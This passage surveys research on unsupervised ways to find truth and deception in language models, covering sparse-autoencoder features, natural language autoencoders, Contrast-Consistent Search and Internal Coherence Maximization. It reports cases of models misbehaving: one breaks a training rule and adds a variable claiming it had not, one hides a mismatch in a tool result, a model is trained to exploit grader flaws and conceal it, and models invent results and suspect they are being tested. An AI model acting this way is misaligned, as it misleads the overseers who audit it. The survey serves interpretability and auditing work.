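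Automatic feature labels can mislead an auditor looking for deception. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined features from GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, while models lied in a game and in examples of insider trading. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive in most of the deceptive examples, so an auditor who trusted those labels would have missed most of the lies. Only one feature, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. A likely explanation is that the labels describe text about deception rather than deception by the model.

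Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing features from examples, but those examples are a kind of label. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares prompts that ask for truthful answers with prompts that ask for deceptive ones, and selects the two features in each layer that differ most between them. One feature in layer 16 is active almost only under truthful instructions, while in layer 32 the strong activity occurs under deceptive ones. Because the instruction is part of the prompt, the features may only be detecting the instruction.

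The lie detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) uses human judgement twice. Its designers searched the written descriptions of SAE features for words such as "lie" and "deceit", then trained a classifier on the 1,598 features they found. The classifier caught most lies while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of honest responses, but when it caught more than 99% of lies, it wrongly flagged over 10% of honest responses.

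When labels are available, it isn't clear that SAE features work better than raw activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained deception probes on SAE features from one layer of Gemma-2-27B and on raw activations from the same model. The SAE features did about as well or slightly worse on most data sets, with some gains where the model was under pressure to produce harmful content.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found a larger gap for four simpler concepts, including tense and sentiment, which labelled probes identified much better than SAE features did. Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over about ten features. Changing the feature most closely tied to one concept often affected other concepts. One of the best SAEs was a variant that learns from the differences between paired texts, so it had side information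 that a list of single activations does not contain.

### Activations put into words

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved over the past year from breaking networks into components towards research with nearer-term uses in safety. In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one product of that year's work, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses English in place of a learned dictionary.

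An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a short description. The reconstructor reads only that description and outputs an activation. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of activations *h* from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
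2. Have the verbaliser write descriptions of each *h*.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into an activation *ĥ*.
4. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression, so that *ĥ* moves closer to *h*.
5. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that give a small error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

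A description can give low reconstruction error without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions drifted into garbled text that reconstructed activations increasingly well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries of text passages. Claude Opus 4.5 writes these summaries, prompted to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. They then penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from that starting point. The method is unsupervised in that nobody labels what an activation contains, but its vocabulary comes from a model trained on human writing.

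A version of the rotation problem applies here too. If the verbaliser swapped the phrases "this is true" and "people believe this", and the reconstructor swapped their meanings to match, every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before. Only the starting summaries and the penalty tie the phrases to their usual meanings, and the summaries mostly describe texts in which truth and popular belief coincide. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does.

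### What the descriptions have revealed

The case closest to honesty comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to work out a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. A separate technique that traces the influence of SAE features confirmed that the model relied on its earlier answer. The conclusion that it had not planned to deceive rests on the researchers' reading of where the descriptions mentioned deception.

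In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a training task that prohibited them and added a variable indicating that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, though the model's visible output never did.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude suspected it was being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Because no one can check these figures against what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that the measure rose and fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from suspicion and when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a feature for artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way, so the results do not establish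 that the model believes it is being tested.

The strongest evidence comes from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. An automated auditor with an NLA identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. SAE features revealed individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the motive behind them. However, the auditor was looking for any explanation of odd behaviour and needed only one correct hint, whereas a truth detector has to judge many statements correctly.

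The descriptions are not reliable enough for that. They often contain false claims about the text, and the rate of such claims stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes are more accurate than details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, since claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check. They also warn that the verbaliser might infer things that the activation does not contain, and that some information may be impossible to put into words. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

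In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests with known answers for NLAs trained on Qwen3-8B, an open model. They asked Qwen to guess the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. This is good evidence that the descriptions can bring out information that a model has but does not report.

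Their test of honesty is less conclusive. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of activations from the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the result as invented. The scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use them to compare versions of the method. The test includes only transcripts with a known fabrication, so it does not measure how often the same phrases appear when a model is honest.

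More training does not always help. All the scores Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved during the first 100 of 500 training iterations. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores declined for identifying a book's period and for revealing the steps behind a mathematical answer. They suggest that the descriptions drop useful information when it contributes little to reconstruction.

Adding supervision reduced false claims. For a short final phase, a language model rewarded claims that it could confirm from the text and penalised those it could refute. It could check a claim such as "the passage concerns Korean history" this way, but the text does not show whether the model under study believes what the passage says.

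## Logical consistency as a mark of truth

A sparse autoencoder does not label its features, so someone has to recognise the one for truth from examples or descriptions. In December 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed recognising truth by its logical consistency instead. If "Cats are mammals" is true, its negation is false, and the same holds for every clear-cut statement. Negating a text does not reverse most properties a language model represents, such as the text's topic or language. They expected few features besides truth to reverse under negation, and designed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) to find one that does.

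### The two losses

For each question *q*, CCS uses the activations of a contrast pair, *x*⁺ ending in "Yes" and *x*⁻ ending in "No", after subtracting the average activation for each ending. Without this normalisation, a probe could succeed by detecting the last word, because giving every *x*⁺ a probability of 1 and every *x*⁻ a probability of 0 never produces a contradiction. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes at least two directions that satisfy the CCS objective, one for knowledge and one for the wording.

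CCS next fits a linear probe *p* that minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over the questions:

consistency loss = (*p*(*x*⁺) + *p*(*x*⁻) − 1)²

confidence loss = min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the confidence loss pushes at least one probability in each pair towards 0. The confidence loss would not be enough alone either, because a probe that assigns 0 to both answers to every question also brings it to zero.

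| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, which requires no labels. To answer a question, they average *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), since both estimate the probability of "Yes". If the probe gives 0.8 to the "Yes" version and 0.3 to the "No" version, they average 0.8 and 0.7 to get 0.75. The answer is then "Yes", provided the probe gives high values to true statements rather than false ones.

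### Results on six models

The experiments covered six models, all old by current standards, and ten data sets, ranging from the sentiment of film reviews to common-sense reasoning. The main baseline was zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question and takes whichever answer it gives the higher probability. Models often favour one answer whatever the question, so Burns and colleagues calibrated this baseline by moving its threshold until half the answers fell on each side. They left the model T0 out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten data sets.

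| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS closed about a quarter of the accuracy gap between prompting and labelled probes, and more than half of its average gain came from T5. It also had a small advantage because the probe's sign was chosen using the correct answers, which kept its accuracy from falling below 50%. Still, CCS was trained without labels or the model's answers, and it was more accurate than prompting. Its accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt.

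Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with absurd answers to other questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so accuracy may have fallen because the text was unusual rather than because it was false. This weakens the evidence that the model internally represented correct answers it did not output. The result also depends on which activations CCS uses. CCS stayed accurate in UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% in the decoder, which produces the answer.

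A test on a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanks is better evidence that CCS does more than recover a model's outputs. The researchers gave the model product reviews with no blanks to fill and put the answer in the middle of the text, so the model's output at the end was unlikely to be informative. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, while a method that used the outputs reached 71.6%.

### Any labelling can have the lowest loss

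The argument for CCS was that few features would satisfy its objective. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the objective does not favour truth over any other way of dividing the questions.

Their first theorem concerns an arbitrary rule *h* that assigns 1 or 0 to every question. It could assign 1 to questions with an even number of letters, such as "Are cats mammals?", which has 14. Define a probe by

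*p*(*x*⁺) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*(*q*).

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The probe's answer is the average of *h*(*q*) and 1 − (1 − *h*(*q*)), which is *h*(*q*). A probe that detects whether the number of letters is even therefore has the lowest possible loss, and no probe for truth can do better.

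Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, but the second theorem shows that, for unrestricted probes, truth still comes no closer to zero loss than any other labelling. Given any probe *p* and any labelling *g*, we can build a new probe that keeps *p*'s outputs wherever its answer matches *g*, and elsewhere replaces *p*(*x*⁺) with 1 − *p*(*x*⁺) and *p*(*x*⁻) with 1 − *p*(*x*⁻). The new probe answers every question as *g* does, except for exact ties. It has the same loss as *p* because the replacement only flips the sign of *p*(*x*⁺) + *p*(*x*⁻) − 1, which is squared in the loss.

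This requires a small change to the confidence loss, because the original version treats 0 and 1 differently. Rejecting both answers gives a lower loss than accepting both, as the table of losses shows. Farquhar and colleagues instead take the minimum of the two probabilities and 1 minus each of them. The replacement only reorders these four numbers, so their minimum stays the same.

### What a linear probe can fit

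CCS uses linear probes, and the activations may have no direction for an even number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues concede that they did not prove a linear probe can represent every labelling. In their discussion of the paper, they put the burden of proof on those who expect linear probes to find knowledge, since nobody has shown that the probes should find it and not many other things. When there are few enough questions relative to the number of activation dimensions, a linear probe can generally represent any labelling of them.

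Suppose there are *N* pairs. After normalisation, the "Yes" activations add up to zero, and so do the "No" activations, so each set spans at most *N* − 1 dimensions and all 2*N* activations together span at most 2*N* − 2. If they do span that many, we can choose θ to give them any scores for which the "Yes" scores add up to zero and the "No" scores add up to zero. This is because such lists of scores form a space of 2*N* − 2 dimensions, and the lists we can produce by varying θ form a subspace of the same dimension.

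Consider any labelling with *m* "Yes" labels and *N* − *m* "No" labels, with at least one of each. For a positive number *c*, let the "Yes" version of each question have a score of *c*/*m* if its label is "Yes" and −*c*/(*N* − *m*) if its label is "No", and let the "No" version have the opposite score. The scores of the "Yes" versions add up to zero, as do those of the "No" versions, so some θ produces them. With *b* = 0, each pair's probabilities add up to exactly 1, because σ(*s*) + σ(−*s*) = 1. As *c* grows, one probability in each pair approaches 0, so the total loss approaches zero.

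For example, if there are four questions and only the first is labelled "Yes", the "Yes" versions could score 15, −5, −5 and −5, which already puts the loss below 0.0001. The only labellings that no θ can produce this way are all "Yes" and all "No", because normalisation gives the "Yes" and "No" versions the same average score.

Burns and colleagues trained on 600 pairs from most of their data sets. A linear probe needs 1,198 dimensions to fit that many pairs freely, and the activations of GPT-J and many later models have 4,096. A probe trained on one wording of 600 questions could therefore bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero for about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ different labellings. By default, though, Burns and colleagues pooled about nine wordings of each question, which would require more than 10,000 dimensions. UnifiedQA's activations have 1,024 dimensions, too few even for one wording. In those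 cases a linear probe cannot fit all these labellings, and counting dimensions doesn't show how many it can fit.

A probe that has fitted coin-flip answers to 600 questions will do no better than chance on new questions, whereas CCS probes also worked on other tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other data sets, slightly more than probes trained on each data set separately. So CCS usually finds something that the model represents across many questions, which rules out coin flips but not popular opinion. We could rule out coin flips even without labels, by checking the probe's loss on new pairs.

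The linear restriction also makes some features harder to find. A question's length is the same in both halves of a pair, so a probe for length gives both halves the same probability, which produces a high loss. To sort questions by length with a low loss, the probe would need a direction that is high for long questions ending in "Yes" and for short ones ending in "No". That combination may be of little use to a network. Truth needs no such combination because one half of each pair is true and the other is false, and the original argument is right about this. But models also represent some odd combinations, since Farquhar and colleagues got linear CCS probes to detect random words they had added to the prompts.

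Other natural properties also reverse within a pair. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) examined one of the data sets on which CCS usually does no better than guessing. Each item describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects, for example that dinner guests went hungry or that they were gracious. In Llama-2-7B, the direction that reversed most strongly between the two options tracked whether the chosen option was unpleasant. The next direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time.

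Schouten and Bloem also trained probes with each loss separately, on five data sets where CCS does well. Average accuracy was between 87% and 100% with both losses, between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. The consistency loss, which expresses the logic of negation, therefore contributes much less than the confidence loss, which was supposed to prevent a useless solution. They explain that a probe can be consistent for a trivial reason, because along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, every probability is close to 0.5 and every pair adds up to about 1. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with large variation, whatever they represent.

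Farquhar and colleagues call the success of CCS "an empirical claim about inductive biases". The prompt, the choice of probe and the training procedure determine which labelling CCS finds among those with equal loss. If that is the weakness, an obvious remedy is to require consistency under other logical operations as well as negation.

### Using "and" to find the true end

If every "true" and "false" label is swapped, each statement and its negation still have opposite labels, so negation cannot be used to tell which end of a direction means "true". Burns and colleagues point out in an appendix that conjunctions can be used to determine this.

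Suppose CCS puts statement A at one end and statement B at the other. One must be true and the other false, so "A and B" is false either way, and the end where it lands is the false end. If A is "Cats are mammals" and B is "Cats are reptiles", then "Cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" should land with B, which marks B's end as false. "A or B" provides a second check, since it is true either way and must land at the true end.

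The argument works because one false part makes an "and" sentence false, but one true part doesn't make it true. Suppose A is true and B is false. With the labels swapped, "A and B" would count as true even though A counts as false. A person can apply this test without knowing anything about cats, because the meaning of "and" is enough to supply the missing bit.

The test requires a probe that reads compound sentences correctly, and Burns and colleagues described it as possible in principle for models that can handle conjunctions. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that even probes trained on labels did poorly on negated statements. Their probes for LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta, correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements but only 37% to 41% of negated versions of such statements, which is worse than guessing. Adding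 the original statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 53% to 60%. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the result depends more on the language model than on the probes. A more capable model may represent compound sentences well enough, but that needs checking before anyone relies on the test.

The test also isn't specific to the model's own beliefs. It would orient a probe for the beliefs of Darwin's contemporaries equally well, because they too would reject a conjunction if they thought any part of it was false.

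### One labelling for every possible world

Even all the Boolean rules together would not leave truth as the only candidate. Take *k* statements that are logically independent, meaning that any combination of truth values is possible. For each combination, truth tables give a value to every sentence built from the *k* statements with "not", "and" and "or", and these values obey every Boolean rule because truth tables express those rules. Conversely, a labelling that obeys the rules is fixed by its values for the *k* statements. So exactly 2^*k* labellings obey the rules, one for each consistent world.

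| A: Cats are mammals | B: The aether carries light | A and B | A or B | Who might hold this view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | False | True | A physicist today |
| True | True | True | True | A physicist in 1870 |
| False | False | False | False | A character in a story |
| False | True | False | True | Someone wrong about both |

Two statements generate 16 logically distinct sentences, including one that is always true and one that is always false, and these form eight pairs of opposites. The negation rule alone allows 2⁸ = 256 ways of labelling them, and applying all the Boolean rules reduces this to four, one for each way the facts about cats and the aether could have turned out. The rules therefore remove every contradiction but don't determine whether either statement is true. Adding longer sentences built from the same two statements doesn't reduce the number of labellings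 further. For 20 independent statements, more than a million labellings remain.

We can reduce the number of consistent worlds by relating statements to each other. Requiring that anything labelled a mammal also be labelled an animal rules out a world in which cats are mammals but not animals. But that requirement is a fact about animals that someone had to supply. Using probabilities instead of "true" and "false" increases the number of possibilities, since every weighted average of consistent worlds obeys the laws of probability.

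*Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) uses no labels to train a verifier, a system that judges whether a model's solutions are correct. Besides negation consistency, the training requires that solutions with the same final answer get the same verdict, and that the probabilities of the different final answers satisfy a joint constraint. When the only constraint across answers was on the sum of their probabilities, the probabilities tended to become equal, much as CCS without its confidence loss can settle on 0.5. If a model has produced four different answers to a problem and exactly one can be right, four labellings satisfy all of these rules, one for each answer, so something other than the rules has to favour the correct answer.

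Extra rules can still eliminate particular rivals, such as majority opinion, which can be inconsistent. Suppose one person accepts both A and B, a second accepts only A, and a third accepts only B. Two of the three accept A and two accept B, but only one accepts "A and B". A probe that tracked the majority view would therefore break the rule for conjunctions, though a probe that tracked any one careful person's view would still satisfy it.

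The model's own beliefs may also break the rules. If a model gives A and B a probability of 70% each and treats them as independent, it gives "A and B" 49%. Its best guesses are "yes" to A, "yes" to B and "no" to "A and B". These guesses are honest under the definition Friedl and colleagues use, but a method that required Boolean consistency would reject them. A rule about probabilities would accept the model's probabilities, but the confidence loss pushes them towards certainty.

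Actual models give more plainly contradictory answers than this. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports that Llama-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. The model's activations might be more consistent than its outputs, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that even a very capable system would have fully coherent probabilities, because computing them is intractable in general, even approximately. Since only the facts are guaranteed to be consistent, a search for the model's beliefs that uses strict consistency rules may favour a simple fiction over its real, slightly inconsistent beliefs.

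### The objection to coherence theories

Philosophers faced the same difficulty long before anyone probed a neural network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* defines a coherence theory as one in which a proposition is true because it coheres with some specified set of propositions. Its main rival, the correspondence theory, holds that a proposition is true because it matches the world. *Against Truth as Coherence* (Woleński, 1996) reduces coherence theories to a scheme in which a statement is true if and only if it belongs to a coherent system.

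Bertrand Russell objected that there are too many coherent systems. His example was Bishop Stubbs, a Victorian historian who was not hanged for murder. We can invent a story in which he was hanged, with a trial and a motive, and make it as coherent as the real history, so coherence gives no reason to prefer the history to the story. The Philosophers' Magazine calls this the standard objection to the theory. In terms of the previous argument, if "Bishop Stubbs was hanged" is one of the *k* independent statements, it is true in half of the 2^*k* worlds.

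In *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, Candlish and Damnjanovic say they believe that none of the philosophers usually labelled coherence theorists held the view in this form, though their paper argues only for a more modest conclusion. Burns and colleagues use consistency to find truth, not to define it, so they can agree with Russell about the bishop. The objection still applies to their test, because if every coherent story passes, the test can't identify the true one.

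A defender of coherence can answer by specifying which propositions a statement has to cohere with, such as those that people believe. The survey describes a similar approach for language models, BeliefBank by Kassner and colleagues, which stores a model's answers and flips those that clash with the rest. This chooses, from many consistent worlds, one close to what the model already says. It can correct an isolated slip, but a misconception that fits with the model's other answers will survive. Anchoring the system to known facts instead would reintroduce labels. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) likewise makes coherence only one of four criteria for a representation of belief, alongside accuracy, uniformity and use.

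A better defense of CCS is that it searches only the consistent stories that the model represents in its activations, and there may be few of them. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this defense to Burns, who hoped that logical consistency would shorten the list of candidates and that a few more bits of information would let researchers identify the model's own knowledge among them.

Whether that works depends on how many coherent points of view a model represents. Farquhar and colleagues expected a great many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own, so further rules of logic would not distinguish them from it. Farquhar and colleagues gave a probability above 95% that CCS would not directly help make AI systems safe, and about 70%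 that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general would not. But they thought it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the beliefs it attributes to others. A method could use such a difference, but someone would first have to find it by studying how models work, since logic applies equally to both.

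## Labels the model generates for itself

Many points of view are logically consistent, so a method needs another criterion to choose among them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, June 2025) proposed using the language model itself to choose, by searching for the set of labels that the model can most easily predict from one another. This method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses the model's predictions rather than its activations. In several tests, it performed about as well as training on correct labels, and researchers have since disagreed about why.

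### Scoring a set of labels

ICM needs a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, and a list of claims. Each claim ends with the words "I think this Claim is", and the model continues with "True" or "False". To score a set of labels *D*, ICM hides one label, shows the model every other claim with its label, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden one. Repeating this for each label gives the set's mutual predictability:

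*P*(*D*) = Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other claims and labels),

where *x*ᵢ is a claim and *y*ᵢ its label. A second term, *I*(*D*), counts contradictions between pairs of labels. The total score is

*U*(*D*) = α*P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*),

with α usually set to 50.

This example uses four claims about two sums, and the consistency rule requires exactly one claim about each sum to be labeled "True". The probabilities below are invented.

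| Labelling | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 9 | Probability of each label, given the other three | *P*(*D*) | Sums that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | False | True | False | 95% | −0.21 | 0 |
| Reversed | False | True | False | True | 80% | −0.89 | 0 |
| Scrambled | True | False | False | True | 50% | −2.77 | 0 |
| All "True" | True | True | True | True | 97% | −0.12 | 2 |

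Three correct labels show the pattern, so a model that can add predicts the fourth with confidence. The scrambled labels follow no rule that the model knows, so it cannot predict the fourth confidently. Mutual predictability alone would select the last row, because models readily continue a run of identical labels. The first three rows contain no contradictions, so consistency alone cannot choose among them, but the correct labelling is the most predictable of the three.

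The reversed labels are just as regular as the correct ones. They score lower only because the model has learned from human text what "True" means.

For school mathematics, Wen and colleagues used a weaker rule than the one in this example. Two solutions to the same problem can't both be labeled "True" if their final answers differ, but every solution can be labeled "False".

### The search

Scoring every possible set of labels for 2,560 claims is out of the question, so ICM builds one gradually:

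1. Give random labels to eight randomly chosen claims.
2. Pick another claim, favouring unlabelled ones that share a question with a labelled claim.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more likely in view of the current labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the best-scoring pair.
5. Accept the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls by an amount *d*, accept it with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), where *T* starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

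The search can revisit claims it has already labelled, so wrong starting labels need not ruin the result. When Wen and colleagues made all eight starting labels wrong, accuracy in one test dropped only moderately. Accuracy was near chance when the search started with no labels, and the search often got stuck when every claim started with a random label.

The repairs in step 4 matter because *U* penalises contradictions only weakly. With α at 50 and each contradictory pair counted twice, one contradiction lowers *U* about as much as a drop in a single label's probability from 52% to 50%. Wen and colleagues found that maximising *U* without repairs left many contradictions.

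### Parity with correct labels

In TruthfulQA, the first of four main tests, the model judges whether answers to questions that invite common misconceptions are correct. In GSM8K-verification, it judges solutions to school mathematics problems. In Alpaca, it decides which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. In the last test, it decides which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table shows how accurate Llama 3.1 models were on new examples after learning from each kind of label.

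| Test | Prompt alone | Reference labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| GSM8K-verification | 48% | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 65.5% (crowd labels) | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | about 65% | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

TruthfulQA matters most here because popular belief is wrong on many of its questions. The Alpaca result shows only that ICM predicted collective opinion better than individual opinions did, since each training label comes from one person and each test answer is the majority vote of four. On gender, the model clearly outperformed the five recruited readers, who averaged 60%.

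Models also learned more from ICM's labels than from equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task. That would be useful in a method for finding what a model believes, but it also means that the errors are probably systematic.

Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant from the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. ICM labelled which of two responses was better, a reward model learned from those labels how to score responses, and reinforcement learning trained the assistant to earn high scores. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus then graded this assistant and a counterpart trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two scored equally well on average, but the unsupervised assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics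 and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were of higher quality. On two difficult sets of comparisons, most of their reward models scored close to chance, while one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

Wen and colleagues designed one test for ICM to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one poem per pair mentioned the word "sun". Told only to judge which poem was better, Llama 70B with ICM did no better than guessing. They conclude that ICM cannot find a concept unless it is already salient to the model.

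The reason is probably that nothing in the word "better" would lead the search to the sun labelling. The labelling itself is probably coherent. "Prefer the poem with the word 'sun'" is an easy rule to infer from a few dozen examples, so a complete set of such labels might well have scored highly.

### Doing without most of the method

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests which parts of ICM are necessary. Its simplest baseline adds a few examples with random labels to the prompt. This closed between 53% and 93% of the performance gap between the prompt alone and a prompt full of correctly labeled examples. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example came within one percentage point of correctly labeled ones. Random labels show the model what the task looks like but carry no information about which answers are right, so most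 of the ability to answer correctly was evidently already in the model.

Bootstrapping uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next. Shrivastava and colleagues combined it with a consistency rule. For each mathematics problem, for instance, they marked the model's most confident solution as true, along with any others that reached the same answer, and marked the rest as false. The combination closed 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning. It did not compute mutual predictability, but bootstrapping may still raise it indirectly, since the model's new labels depend on its earlier ones.

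Bootstrapping is also much faster than ICM. It labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours to label 256 on Llama 70B because each step recalculates the probability of every label so far.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code, even after confirming the settings with its creators. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 examples. Someone without the correct answers could not have seen this peak and so would not have known to stop there.

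They also found that true labels had leaked into the TruthfulQA experiment through the consistency rule. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes a rule that two different answers to a question cannot both be correct. The rule actually used required two answers to a question to have the same label if their true labels matched, and different labels if they did not. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and four of the answers, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, have the same true label. The model therefore has to accept all four or reject all four, so if it recognises that one is clearly wrong, it must reject the other three as well.

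This weakens the TruthfulQA result, which bears most directly on truth, but Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately when they dropped the rule. The follow-up kept the rule to allow comparison, so its TruthfulQA figures have the same flaw.

The unsupervised methods also matched training on correct labels only when the training sets were small. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points. The unsupervised methods improved less, usually not at all, and sometimes collapsed to 50–55%. Large sets of correct labels probably teach the model something new, which its own labels cannot do. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found a similar limit in reinforcement learning that rewards a model for confident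 answers or for agreeing with its own majority vote. Such rewards strengthen whatever the model already favours. Accuracy rises at first if the model's confident answers tend to be correct, but it eventually falls.

In the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a mentor of follow-up work said they had become more sceptical that the method depends on mutual predictability. Another participant, who was replicating the project, attributed the results to consistency and to "semantic anchors" in the prompts, such as the word "truthfulness".

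### Who supplied the concept?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical account of where the missing supervision comes from. They study a close relative of ICM's score, in which the model predicts each answer from the earlier ones only. If the order of the answers makes no difference, these log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole set:

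log *p*(*y*₁) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁) + … = log *p*(*y*₁, *y*₂, …).

The most coherent set of answers is thus the one to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already contains the supervision, and that the method should work when that model closely approximates the source of the right answers. Their guarantee concerns a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, which they caution is weaker than showing the method is best in practice.

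The most likely set of answers need not contain the most popular answer to each question. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% split evenly among four combinations without mayonnaise, at 17.5% each. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, even though mayonnaise is less popular than mustard on burgers and less popular than ketchup on fries. A minority with a unified view can therefore outweigh a majority whose views differ. This makes it easier to find the truth when people make different errors, but harder when they share a consistent misconception.

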